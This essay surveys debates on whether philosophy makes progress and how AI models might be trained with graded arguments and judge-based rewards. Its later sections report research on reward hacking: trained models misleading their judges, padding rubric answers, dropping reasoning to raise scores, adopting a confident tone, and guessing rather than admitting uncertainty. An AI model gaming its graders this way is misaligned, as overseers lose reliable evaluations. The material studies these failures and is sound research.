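Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, thinks philosophy obviously makes some progress, and asks why it doesn't make more. His thesis is that there has been no large collective convergence to the truth on the big questions. Each part of this phrase has a definite meaning:

- *Big questions* are those that philosophers thought big at the start of the period, such as how mind and body are related. Today's list would be a biased sample, because disagreement helps keep a question on it.
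- *Convergence* is an increase in agreement on whichever answer is most popular at the end of the period.
- *Collective* means across the whole profession. One philosopher or school may have found the truth without persuading the rest.
- *Large* means as large as in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology over the same period. Chalmers allows that perhaps 10–20% more philosophers had true beliefs about the big questions of 1809 in 2009 than in 1809, which would be progress, but less than in those sciences.
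- *To the truth* is there because agreement on a false answer would be a step backwards. A philosopher who believes in God will see the profession's move towards atheism that way.

The argument has two premises. The first is that philosophers have converged less on their big questions than scientists have on theirs. The second is that, if so, philosophers have also converged less on the truth. The second premise isn't automatically true, since scientists might have converged strongly on falsehoods while philosophers moved slowly towards the truth. But Chalmers thinks agreement among scientists is at least as likely to be correct as agreement among philosophers, which seems a safe assumption.

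The evidence for the first premise is suggestive but incomplete. The 2009 survey found wide disagreement, but a single survey cannot measure change, and there is no survey of philosophers or physicists from 1809 to compare it with. Chalmers therefore compares two lists of problems. By 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert set in 1900, and had partly solved seven. Philosophers have not reached full agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). The comparison somewhat favours mathematics, because Hilbert looked for problems that were hard but within reach, while Russell suspected that many of his were beyond human ability. However, the difference is too large for this to explain all of it.

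Peter van Inwagen, whom Chalmers quotes, makes a harsher comparison. He admits that physicists working at the limits of particle physics disagree as much as philosophers do. But physicists also have a large body of settled theory and accurate measurement, whereas the cutting edge of philosophy "is pretty much the whole of it." This is slightly too strong, because philosophers do have settled results, such as Arrhenius's theorems about populations. Those theorems show which claims conflict, though, and can't be used to predict what will happen as settled physics can.

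### Aristotle in the logic class

Dietrich (2011), in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, denies that philosophy has made any progress. He imagines Aristotle attending lectures at a modern university. Aristotle is so astonished by the physics and biology that he faints, but he follows the metaphysics and ethics easily and raises his hand to correct the professor.

Colleagues often reply that modern philosophers have tools Aristotle lacked, such as modal logic. Dietrich asks which true theories these tools have produced, and why philosophers don't agree on them. He makes a similar argument about moral progress. Most people now know that slavery is wrong, he says, but political leaders and activists brought about that change, and philosophers still can't agree on *why* it is wrong.

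Dietrich's thought experiment doesn't put Aristotle in a logic class, where he would be nearly as lost as in physics. Aristotle's system can't show that if all horses are animals, then every horse's head is the head of an animal. The logic that Gottlob Frege published in 1879 can, and a theorem prover now finds the proof at once. Dietrich mentions that Aristotle could not have imagined modern logics, but counts them only as a way of keeping up to date. This makes his conclusion much less surprising, because if only a true theory that most philosophers accept counts as progress, new methods, refutations and proofs are excluded from the start.

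### Why big theories survive refutation

Chalmers attributes the lack of convergence to premises that opponents can deny without giving up much. He calls an argument decisive if it uses only premises and inferences that the whole community regards as practically undeniable. Mathematicians and scientists have many decisive arguments for surprising conclusions, and philosophers have few.

Free will is a good example. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, and compatibilists think people could be free even if it is true. An old argument against compatibilism is that people are responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise, and that nobody could have if determinism is true.

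In 1969 Harry Frankfurt attacked the first premise. In a common version of his case, a hidden device will force a man to vote for a certain candidate if he is about to choose another. He chooses that candidate on his own, so the device does nothing. He seems responsible for his vote, although he could not have voted differently.

Many philosophers accept Frankfurt's conclusion, but some opponents of compatibilism now argue instead that people are responsible only if they are the ultimate source of their acts, which determinism would also rule out. Compatibilism had 59% support in 2009, so the larger question of whether it is true remains open. Chalmers compares the surviving philosophical views to a fractal, with small pieces missing everywhere but few large regions gone.

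### Problems that philosophers may already have solved

Stoljar, in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that philosophers have solved big problems and then overlooked it, because newer problems on the same topics took their place. He begins with the structure of these problems. Many consist of three claims that can't all be true, one of which sets a limit on what can be true or what it is reasonable to believe. Stoljar calls this the boundary thesis. René Descartes's mind-body problem had this form:

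1. Every truth is about extension in space, or depends on truths about extension.
2. Truths about thought are not like this.
3. There are truths about thought.

Descartes argued that the mind is not material because thought doesn't depend on extension. His argument assumed that matter is the same thing as extension. After his death, philosophers and scientists came to agree that matter fills space and is not space itself. Thought may therefore depend on matter even if it doesn't depend on extension, so Descartes's argument fails.

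David Hume's problem of induction is Stoljar's other main example. Hume argued that it is never rational to infer that all emeralds are green from the fact that every observed emerald has been green. According to Stoljar, Hume assumed that such an inference is rational only if the evidence guarantees the conclusion. Almost all philosophers now reject this assumption, because evidence can support a conclusion by making it probable. Stoljar concludes that philosophers have solved reasonably many big problems and should expect to solve more.

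The obvious objection to claims of progress is that philosophers still argue about induction and about mind and body. Stoljar replies that a topic can last for centuries while the questions about it change. Historians still write about the fall of Rome, but nobody infers that they have learned nothing. Peter Slezak, in a reply also titled *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, says that Stoljar ignores the historical evidence and that some controversies about the mind have remained essentially unchanged since the seventeenth century.

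Much of this dispute is about how finely to divide the questions. Philosophers have settled that Descartes's argument from extension fails to prove that the mind is not physical, but not whether the mind is physical, the question Descartes wanted to answer. Similarly, rejecting Hume's assumption removes one reason to doubt induction but doesn't by itself explain why we should trust it. A trainer could use both results as examples of failed arguments, but not as answers to the larger questions.

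Stoljar has a good reply to those who dismiss such results as merely negative. When three claims conflict, the only way to solve the problem is to reject or modify one of them. A consistency check shows that at least one is false, and philosophers make a further advance if they find out which.

The decline of logical positivism fits this pattern. The positivists' requirement that statements be testable, unless they are true by definition, was a boundary thesis. In 1936 A. J. Ayer proposed that a statement is testable if, together with some other premise, it implies an observation that the premise doesn't imply alone. But take the statement "the Absolute is lazy" and the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white." Together they imply that this is white, which the premise alone does not, so the statement counts as testable. The same method works for any nonsensical statement. Ayer published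 a stricter definition in 1946, but three years later Alonzo Church showed that, for any statement, the new definition counted either the statement or its denial as testable.

Hardly anyone now defends the doctrine in its original form. Church's result is a proof, so it is as secure as anything in philosophy. However, it refutes only Ayer's definition and does not show where the boundary between meaningful and meaningless statements lies, or whether there is one.

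Other apparent defeats did not last. In 1951 W. V. Quine attacked the distinction between statements true because of what their words mean and statements true because of how the world is. The distinction was unpopular for decades, which Chalmers attributes partly to Quine's power in the profession and influence on graduate students. By 2009, 65% of philosophers accepted it. A trainer who relied on prevailing opinion while the distinction was unpopular would have rewarded the answer that most philosophers later rejected.

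### Questions that became sciences

Many philosophers explain the lack of convergence in philosophy by pointing out that its successful areas become new sciences. Chalmers thinks this explanation is partly right but incomplete, because the new sciences often leave the original question open, as psychology did with the relation between mind and body. The explanation also doesn't account for why new methods answered some questions but failed for centuries to answer others.

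The part of logic that became a science was the part that someone found a way to check. Whether a conclusion follows from given premises in a given formal system is now a mathematical question, and programs can often answer it. Logicians still face the philosophical question of which system people ought to reason with, and they are almost evenly divided over classical logic.

This kind of progress may be the most valuable for training, because it produces a new verifier. Without Frege's logic, no program could have found the contradiction in the axioms of Gödel's argument for God's existence, even though that logic doesn't settle whether God exists. A philosopher who turned one part of a moral question into something a program can test might help someone training a model more than one who wrote the best essay on the whole question.

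### Progress without agreement

Suppose a hundred philosophers all accept a false theory, and a new argument persuades 40 of them to adopt the true one. Forty more people now believe the truth, but agreement has fallen sharply, since two of the hundred chosen at random will disagree about 48% of the time.

Dellsén, Lawler and Norton argue in *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?* that a subject can make progress in this way even as disagreement increases. They think disagreement threatens our ability to *recognize* progress. In the example, an observer who doesn't know which theory is true would see the same thing if a bad argument had led 40 people into error.

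Herman Cappelen defends the view that philosophy has made progress by comparing philosophers to people searching a haystack for a golden coin. As soon as one of them finds it, they can all say "we have found it." The difficulty is that many philosophers offer different answers, and each is sure that theirs is right.

Dellsén, Lawler and Norton's *Thinking about Progress* applies four accounts of scientific progress to philosophy. The accounts lead to different conclusions about the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. On the truthlikeness account, a subject advances when its theories come closer to the whole truth, so even a false theory can be an advance, as this one probably was over the view that any true belief is knowledge. On the problem-solving account, progress means having fewer or less important open problems, so Gettier may have set philosophy back at first by reopening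 a question that had seemed closed. On the knowledge account, philosophers made progress when they came to know that the theory was false. On the understanding account, they made more progress if Gettier's counterexamples also helped them see what knowledge depends on.

In *What Is Philosophical Progress?*, Dellsén, Firing and colleagues defend a version of the understanding account. They argue that philosophy progresses when it puts people in a position to represent more accurately or fully how things depend on one another. A published distinction or counterexample can do this before it has persuaded anyone. They criticize longer lists of kinds of progress, such as Chalmers's, because these give no way to tell which of two periods achieved more. Their single standard is an improvement in principle, but comparing two periods would still require a way to measure understanding.

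### Is convergence the right goal?

Keren, in *Disagreement, Progress, and the Goal of Philosophy*, argues that philosophy's primary goal, if it has one, is to understand problems, which is different from knowing their answers. If a perfectly reliable oracle announced that there are objective moral facts but gave no reasons, philosophers would know the answer to a big question but understand little more than before. This shows that they want more than correct answers, but correct answers still matter, because a laboratory deciding whether to experiment on pigs has to act on some answer.

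Helton (2022), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, raises a more radical worry. She imagines two communities of philosophers, both as large and long-lived as one likes. One agrees on nearly all the big questions, while the other never settles on anything for long. Helton finds it obvious that something is wrong with the first. She concludes that either convergence is a sign of some defect, or present methods are so primitive that no amount of work with them could produce philosophical knowledge.

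A simpler explanation is that we suspect the first community of dogmatism. Helton thinks she can answer such explanations, but this one is hard to dismiss. Nobody finds it sinister that mathematicians agree about prime numbers, because we know how they came to agree, but we know nothing about how her imagined philosophers did.

Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, doubts that philosophers' agreement, even if they reached it, would be evidence of truth. Her reason is myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of what one already believes. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each group was more convinced by the study that supported its view. Later research has found that intelligent people are no less prone to this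 bias. A majority view among philosophers may therefore reflect the opinions they started with.

Smith concludes that we lack good reason to treat agreement on any given philosophical question as a reliable sign of truth. This seems too strong when people come to agree despite their earlier convictions. Laurence BonJour abandoned the theory of justification he had spent years defending, and Frank Jackson gave up his famous argument that the mind is not wholly physical. Smith regards such conversions as rare exceptions to a general tendency, but they are informative because they are rare.

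Suppose, with made-up figures, that committed philosophers give up a view 10% of the time when they meet a sound argument against it and 2% of the time when they meet an unsound one. A change of mind then multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by five, while a refusal to change lowers them by only about 8%. A trainer might learn more from a few documented changes of mind than from a large survey, though some philosophers change their minds because of fashion.

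### What the record offers as training labels

Chalmers asked philosophers online for arguments that nearly everyone in the field regards as establishing their conclusions. He names 15 of the suggestions besides Gettier's, and most of them refute a fairly specific view. One is directed against logical behaviourism, the theory that being in pain is just behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. The argument is that a perfect actor could behave exactly like someone in pain without feeling any. Another is the case of the surgeon who kills one patient to save five, which counts against simple versions of utilitarianism.

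A trainer could turn such cases into exercises by giving a model the theory and rewarding it for finding what is wrong. The record also contains useful distinctions. Saul Kripke argued that a statement can be necessarily true although nobody could know it without investigation, as with "water is H₂O." A trainer could reward a model for noticing an argument that confuses being necessarily true with being knowable without investigation. Conditional results would work too, such as what total utilitarianism implies about very large populations. The record doesn't contain many accepted answers to big questions. Even the few positive conclusions on Chalmers's list, such as Descartes's proof of his own existence, are mostly not answers of this kind.

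Such labels have to be precise. The surgeon case counts against the view that we should judge each act by its consequences. It doesn't refute two-level utilitarianism, the view that people should usually follow rules that have good consequences overall, so a model that learned that utilitarianism is refuted would have learned something false. Some items on the list are also disputed, including the argument that the existence of evil disproves God.

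The shortage of successful theories also makes training data unbalanced. If 900 of 1,000 theories in a training set are labelled "refuted", a model can score 90% by rejecting everything, while wrongly rejecting the other 100. A balanced set would need theories that deserve to survive and counterexamples that fail, but philosophers have less reason to publish an objection that doesn't work. Trainers would probably have to ask people to grade arguments to get the missing examples.

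### What each view would reward

Suppose a model writes an essay on whether scientists may experiment on pigs. If progress in philosophy means convergence on the truth, the trainer should reward the right verdict. But people don't agree on which verdict is right, and the majority's opinion would be a weak substitute for a correct label.

A trainer who wanted better arguments could use a standard that Chalmers says many philosophers share. By this standard, a good argument has premises that have some support of their own and are not too closely tied to the conclusion, and it might persuade someone who is undecided. Philosophers can often agree that an argument meets this standard while disagreeing about whether it succeeds. But how many people an argument persuades also depends on what they already believed. Chalmers suspects that he and Andy Clark won more converts to the idea that a mind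 can extend into objects such as a notebook than he did with his arguments against physicalism, because fewer people had a firm opinion about the extended mind.

As Dellsén and colleagues describe Helen Beebee's view, philosophers make progress by finding coherent sets of views that survive examination, and deciding which set is best adds no further progress. If so, the model should lay out the possible positions on pigs and what someone holding each one would have to accept. *Making Philosophical Progress* similarly counts new "philosophical devices" for thinking about the world as progress. Rewarding the model for laying out positions suits the existing checks, because a consistency check can show that a position fails. But there are infinitely many consistent theories, so the trainer would still need some way to decide which are worth including.

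If the goal is understanding, the trainer could test the essay's readers by asking them to work out what each theory implies about experiments on pigs bred to feel no pain. Many such questions have definite answers, so the trainer could score them quickly. But readers could get full marks even if every theory in the essay were false. Dellsén and colleagues would count the result as greater understanding only if the readers also had a more accurate picture of what makes such experiments right or wrong.

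### Whether machines would meet the same obstacles

How much we can infer about machines from the record depends on why people have made so little progress. According to some explanations, the problem lies in the questions. Chalmers considers whether some areas have no objective truths, and whether some disputes persist because people use the same word in different senses. Both explanations may be partly right, but he notes that real disagreement often remains after people clarify their terms, and that anyone who denies moral truth still has to argue for that denial.

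Thomas Nagel thinks the problems arise because we can see the world both from inside our own experience and from outside it, and the two views conflict. For example, we seem free from inside, but from outside we seem to be the product of causes. Dietrich extends this to clashes between points of view in general. He predicts that philosophy will remain as it is for as long as any intelligent beings have points of view, even after humans are gone, so if he is right, better machines won't help philosophy progress.

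Other explanations concern philosophy's methods. Philosophical claims may be too far from any data, although Chalmers points out that scientists have settled questions about the distant past and the very small. Helton suggests that the methods might be primitive. If they are, a model that learned only to imitate philosophers would have the same problem. A machine would have to invent a better method, because running a million copies of the imitator would not help. In Helton's account, even an arbitrarily large community could not reach knowledge with primitive methods.

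The explanations based on human shortcomings apply least directly to AI. Philosophers may defend their early opinions, follow prominent teachers or gain more from disagreeing than from agreeing. A developer could remove some of these pressures, though a model trained on philosophers' writing might still copy the resulting biases. Humans may also lack the intelligence that philosophy requires. Van Inwagen argues that, given the record, we are probably not far above the required level. Since it would be a coincidence if we were exactly at that level, he concludes that we are probably below it. Chalmers replies that humans seem barely able to do advanced science and mathematics, yet have answered a vast range of questions in both. He adds that if van Inwagen is right, more intelligent artificial beings might still find the answers.

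Colin McGinn also thinks philosophical problems have solutions that human minds are unsuited to finding. Dietrich says that, on this view, we would not understand the solutions even if aliens explained them to us, just as a dog could not follow an account of how people make dog toys. A machine might then solve the problem of free will and be unable to convince anyone that it had.

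## Training models on graded arguments

Two philosophers who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true may still agree that one objection to it is serious and that another misses the point. If such agreement is common, a trainer could reward a model for good arguments without knowing which conclusions are correct. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected grades for arguments to test this idea.

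They focus on questions that have no answer key or agreed method, but on which people can make progress by arguing. In one of their examples, Alice proposes utilitarianism. Bob could object that it conflicts with our judgements about trolley cases, or that it runs into trouble when amounts of welfare are infinite. Both objections are sensible if Alice has not addressed them. But if she proposed the theory only for finite cases, the objection about infinity is almost irrelevant, whether or not utilitarianism is true. A grader can therefore assess an objection better after reading the text it attacks.

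The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 texts, on topics that include ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and politics. Language models wrote about half of the critiques, and the researchers chose some of these because the best AI judges disagreed about them. People graded each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

- *Centrality*: how much damage the text would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
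- *Strength*: how far the critique refutes those claims.
- *Correctness*: how much of the critique is true.
- *Clarity*: how precisely a careful reader can work out what it means.
- *Dead weight*: how much of it contributes nothing.
- *Single issue*: whether it sticks to one point.
- *Overall*: its quality, all things considered, starting from strength multiplied by centrality.

If a critique scores 0.5 for strength and 0.5 for centrality, the product is 0.25, so a reader who fully believed the text should lose a quarter of their confidence in it. Graders give a critique no credit for strength if it only reports that most philosophers reject a view, so the grades are meant to measure something other than the majority opinions in the PhilPapers surveys.

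### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that purely factual premises can never imply a moral conclusion, which they call the gap between "is" and "ought". One text in the dataset claims to bridge it with this argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid. According to the text, both premises are factual, because one describes what somebody believes and the other describes how accurate her beliefs are.

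One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". All three graders gave it 1 for centrality and clarity, but at most 0.1 for strength and at most 0.05 overall. The premise does contain the word, but only in a report of Aunt Dahlia's opinion, and that report could be accurate even if nobody had any moral obligations.

A better critique is that the problem lies in premise 2. The argument works only if this premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The same three people gave this critique 1 for strength and between 0.95 and 1 overall.

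Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9 overall, on the grounds that premise 1 smuggles in moral content. To measure such mistakes, Cooper and colleagues add up the gaps between two sets of grades:

error = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × correctness + 0.1 × clarity + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term on the right is the size of the gap on that grade. If the human grader found the critique very unclear, only the clarity and overall grades count. Opus gave the critique 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness, while Emery Cooper gave it 0 for both and 0 overall. They agreed on everything else, so the error was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73, one of the model's largest in the dataset.

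A defender of the argument could reply that premise 2 is only about one woman's accuracy and mentions no obligation. A grader who gives the better critique full marks has to reject this reply, so grading an argument sometimes means taking a side on a philosophical question.

### How far the graders agreed

Cooper graded nearly all the critiques, and five other people graded between 25 and 211 each. On the critiques that Cooper and Oesterheld both graded, their grades differed by 0.139 on average. Two other graders differed from Cooper by 0.151 and 0.159. GPT-5, the best of the models tested, differed from her by 0.20 to 0.21 on the same sets.

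In a separate test, four people graded the same 52 critiques and two others graded some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours discussing their grades in meetings. They were told to change a grade only for a reason to do with the argument, not because others disagreed. If we treat the average of the final grades as correct, each person's average error was between 0.081 and 0.127 for their first grades and between 0.058 and 0.069 for their final grades. GPT-5's error was 0.169.

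Most of the large disagreements came from reading a text differently or from expecting different amounts of detail, and discussion resolved all but three. One was over a text which argues that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique was that it would be odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Overall grades ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how convincing graders found the comparison. Another was over a proposal to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Grades ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, because graders disagreed about whether anyone making the proposal would already have taken this into account.

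The best evidence for the researchers' idea is a critique whose strength the graders largely agreed on, even though some accepted its conclusion and others rejected it. But four of the six graders also built the dataset, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other graders might have disagreed more about intuitions. The first grades are also better evidence than the final ones, because the graders reached the final ones together. A harder test would be to have committed utilitarians and committed opponents of utilitarianism grade objections to each other's views.

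### How well models grade

Cooper and colleagues also tested how well models could rank critiques of the same text. The penalty for putting two critiques in the wrong order is the difference between their human grades, so reversing grades of 0.45 and 0.43 adds a penalty of only 0.02. The average penalty was 0.080 for GPT-5, 0.083 for OpenAI's o3-pro, 0.090 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.173 for random guessing. A few small models did no better than random guessing. Since random guessing gets about half of the comparisons wrong, GPT-5 got roughly 23% wrong, weighted by the difference in grades. Newer and larger models usually did better, and all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better still.

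Giving models extra time to reason before answering did not typically help. Across ten pairs of similar models, the reasoning version did better in six, worse in three and equally well in one, and most of the differences were small. For example, extra reasoning lowered Opus 4.1's loss from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess is that developers train such reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophical arguments.

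This would count against the hope that RLVR will produce philosophical ability as a by-product, but the evidence is limited. The standard prompt told every model to think step by step, so the comparison was between shorter and longer reasoning. In some of the failures, a model also reached a verdict after very little reasoning, and the researchers prevented some of these by putting examples in the prompt.

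A more serious limitation for training is that a critique's style often reveals its grade. Critiques by models are disproportionately weak, and long ones by the researchers are almost always strong. A model could therefore score well as a grader by recognizing who wrote a critique. If its grades were used as a reward, the system in training could learn to imitate the researchers' style without learning to argue as well as they do.

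### Rewarding a model for arguing well

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind used grades of this general kind as a reward to train Gemma-4 4B, a small language model, to argue about moral dilemmas. They hoped that a model that argued better would also judge better.

A larger model found 185 dilemmas in *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, and translated each into logic as a situation and two duties. The solver Z3 checked whether a person could fulfil either duty but not both. The 156 dilemmas that passed left the model being trained no easy compromise to exploit. Z3 could not check whether each translation was faithful to the novel, or which duty mattered more.

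The researchers combined each dilemma with five ethical outlooks, such as utilitarianism and Immanuel Kant's ethics of duty. For each combination, the model wrote eight arguments and then acted as the judge of its own work. It compared all 28 pairs twice, once in each order, on qualities such as logic, persuasiveness and whether the argument answered likely objections. If its preference depended on the order, the pair counted as a tie. A statistical model turned the results into a strength for each argument:

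P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + ν eᵇ)

Here a and b are the strengths of the two arguments, and ν, which is greater than 1, allows for ties. With ν = 1.5, two equally strong arguments would each win 40% of the time and tie 20% of the time. The reward was an argument's strength minus a penalty for length.

The model was a fairly good judge to begin with. On 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, it gave the same verdict whichever argument came first about two-thirds of the time. Those consistent verdicts matched the public's preference in 78.5% of cases, and in 93% of cases where that preference was strongest.

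The researchers then tested the model on questions from outside its training. They also tested the untrained model with four carefully chosen examples in its prompt.

| Test | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma flips when the options change places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Gives hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
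| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the way the user frames the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | no comparable test |

Training made the model more decisive and less sensitive to order, but did not improve its judgment. It sided with the narrator almost as often as before, accepted users' framing more often and did slightly worse on the fables. The model itself scored the results for hedging and framing. When a larger model scored framing, the rate of acceptance was far higher, but it still rose with training.

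### What the reward taught

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that the reward favoured a confident style. Of the language features that changed consistently, words such as "must" and "should" were most strongly associated with a high reward, and their use rose sharply. The model used "because" less and "thus" more, justifying its claims less and deriving obligations from them more. This happened under all five outlooks. The model had learned a tone of voice more than a moral theory. Under Kantian prompts, its use of Kantian terms fell from 21.9 to 18.9 per thousand words.

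One suggestion is that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts takes its premises from the easiest source, usually the user's description of the problem. This would explain why the model became both more decisive and easier to lead. The untrained model given four examples fits the same pattern, since it was the most decisive of the three and the most accepting of users' framing. But nobody has tested whether the two tendencies increase together during training.

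The improvement in consistency could not have raised accuracy much. When one option is correct and the model's verdict flips with the order of the options, the model is right in one order and wrong in the other. If training makes that verdict stable, the model becomes right in both orders or wrong in both. Reducing flips by 7.7 percentage points could therefore raise or lower accuracy by at most 3.85 points. A model could even avoid flips entirely without assessing the arguments, by always choosing the option with the shorter name.

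The researchers ran each version of the experiment only once, on one small model, and no person graded the trained model's arguments. Two variations, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, also made the model more consistent without improving its judgement. Since the model always judged itself, it is unclear whether a separate, stronger judge would have rewarded the same style.

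### Stronger judges and longer rubrics

Models still exploit better judges, but in different ways. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated one large model as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Some judges reasoned before grading and others graded immediately. On a fixed set of answers, the two kinds agreed with the large model about equally well.

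They had very different effects as rewards. When models were trained against the judges that graded immediately, their rewards kept rising but their scores from the standard eventually fell. Models trained against the reasoning judges scored highly with the standard too, but by learning to mislead it. One of them, a small model with 8 billion parameters, also fooled a different judge and won about 90% of creative writing comparisons against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A judge that does well on a fixed collection, such as Cooper's 951 critiques, may therefore still be a bad reward.

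Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of specific criteria to check one at a time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that in medicine and science this works better than asking for a single overall grade. But the usual method of adding up points lets a model miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with advice nobody asked for, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows with medical advice. In one example, the instruction to call an ambulance appeared only after 2,165 characters. Training raised the rubric scores, but the trained model's advice was less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged on separate criteria from physicians.

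The same flaw would inflate the score of the bad critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument. Cooper gave the critique full marks for centrality, clarity and sticking to one issue, and it had no dead weight. If a rubric gave one point each for these four qualities, strength and correctness, the critique would score four out of six despite refuting nothing. Multiplying strength by centrality would give it zero, because its strength is zero.

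Even a perfect grader can't enforce a criterion that isn't in the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that stronger graders made fewer mistakes in judging whether answers met each criterion. But when the rubric omitted important kinds of failure, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring each round of answers on a random subset of the criteria, so that a model can't rely on a fixed template. This might discourage padding in a philosophy essay, but it would not expose a false premise that none of the criteria covered.

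Another remedy is to make the judge's scores reflect its uncertainty. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that when a judge gives answers a score of 0.8, about 80% of them should be correct. For mathematical proofs, a trainer can compare the scores with known results. In philosophy, a trainer could check whether 80% of experts approve of such answers, which is useful but measures approval rather than correctness.

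Judges also can't assess what they aren't shown. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) trained a model against a judge that read only its final answers. Adding a bonus for shorter reasoning cut the average length of the reasoning from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's scores improved. Even a milder version of the bonus lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by more than 25 points. That damage could be detected because the test's answers could be checked. A philosophical essay with no reasoning behind it might be much harder to spot.

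### Moral answers that look alike

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, trained two models on moral dilemmas with human-written rubrics. The best training method raised one model's rubric score from 0.37 to 0.67 and the other's from 0.44 to 0.69. A method that looks for a variety of high-scoring answers reached only 0.60 and 0.61, although the researchers had expected it to do best because a dilemma may have several defensible answers. They found that high-scoring moral answers were usually more alike than high-scoring solutions to mathematical problems, and concluded that training on moral questions doesn't need special methods to preserve variety.

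This holds only for the rewards they used. Their rubrics award points for things like weighing everyone's interests and giving practical recommendations. Two careful essays on experimenting on pigs could disagree about whether the experiments are permissible, yet mention the same interests and recommend similar safeguards, so a measure of overall meaning might place them close together. The comparison with mathematics also rests on pictures of a handful of cases.

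The judge is another reason for caution. GPT-5 was too expensive to use throughout training, so Zhang and colleagues trained a much smaller model to copy its grades. The smaller model matched 87% of GPT-5's grades for everyday dilemmas, but only 69% when the task was to reason within a particular philosophical theory.

### Proposing, evaluating and changing one's mind

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts. People propose ideas and arguments, they evaluate them, and the arguments they encounter change their state of mind, which affects how they do both in future.

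Gettier proposed his counterexamples, readers accepted them, and philosophers then became suspicious of any definition of knowledge that allowed a belief to be true by luck. An evaluator trained on philosophers' grades from 1960, three years before Gettier's paper, might have given his objection a high grade, but doing so would not have made it grade the next such definition any lower.

Dai sees no good reason to be confident that a model can safely be trained to imitate only how philosophers evaluate arguments, leaving out how they propose ideas and how their state of mind changes. He thinks it is tempting to train only on evaluation and then search for the arguments the model scores most highly, and that this might work. The other two parts are also harder to learn, because there are few examples of people proposing good new ideas and the changes in a philosopher's state of mind are hidden.

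The grades in Cooper's dataset fit this description well. They record evaluations, and graders following the rubric imagine that they have not yet thought of any objections. The dataset does contain some evidence of people changing their minds, because it keeps the original grade with any revision and the reason for it. But a note that a grader had overlooked an interpretation doesn't show what else that grader will now notice.

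The shortage of examples that Dai described in 2019 looks less serious now that models can produce thousands of philosophical objections, although those in the dataset were often weak. Changing how one evaluates arguments remains difficult. In the DeepMind experiment, the judge was the same model as the writer, so it changed during training, but because of rewards and not because an argument had convinced it. When the researchers retested it on human-written arguments, its preference depended on the order of the arguments in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%.

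### Whether RLVR narrows a model's ideas

Training could also damage a model's ability to propose ideas. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, a blog post at Inspecting Intelligence, suggests that RLVR may make models worse at philosophy even as it improves their mathematics and code. If so, the best model for philosophy might be an earlier version, saved before this training was complete.

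The post describes three ways this could happen. RLVR might reduce the range of ideas a model produces, make its writing formulaic or hard to follow, or teach it never to admit uncertainty. The last could happen because "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right gets more reward on average. As evidence of overconfidence, the post notes that OpenAI's o3 made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor o1. Nobody seems to have measured whether RLVR also makes models treat open philosophical questions as settled.

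There is more evidence about the range of ideas, most of it from mathematics. Researchers let a model try each problem many times and count the problems it solves at least once. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Its average on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%. But with a hundred attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only one.

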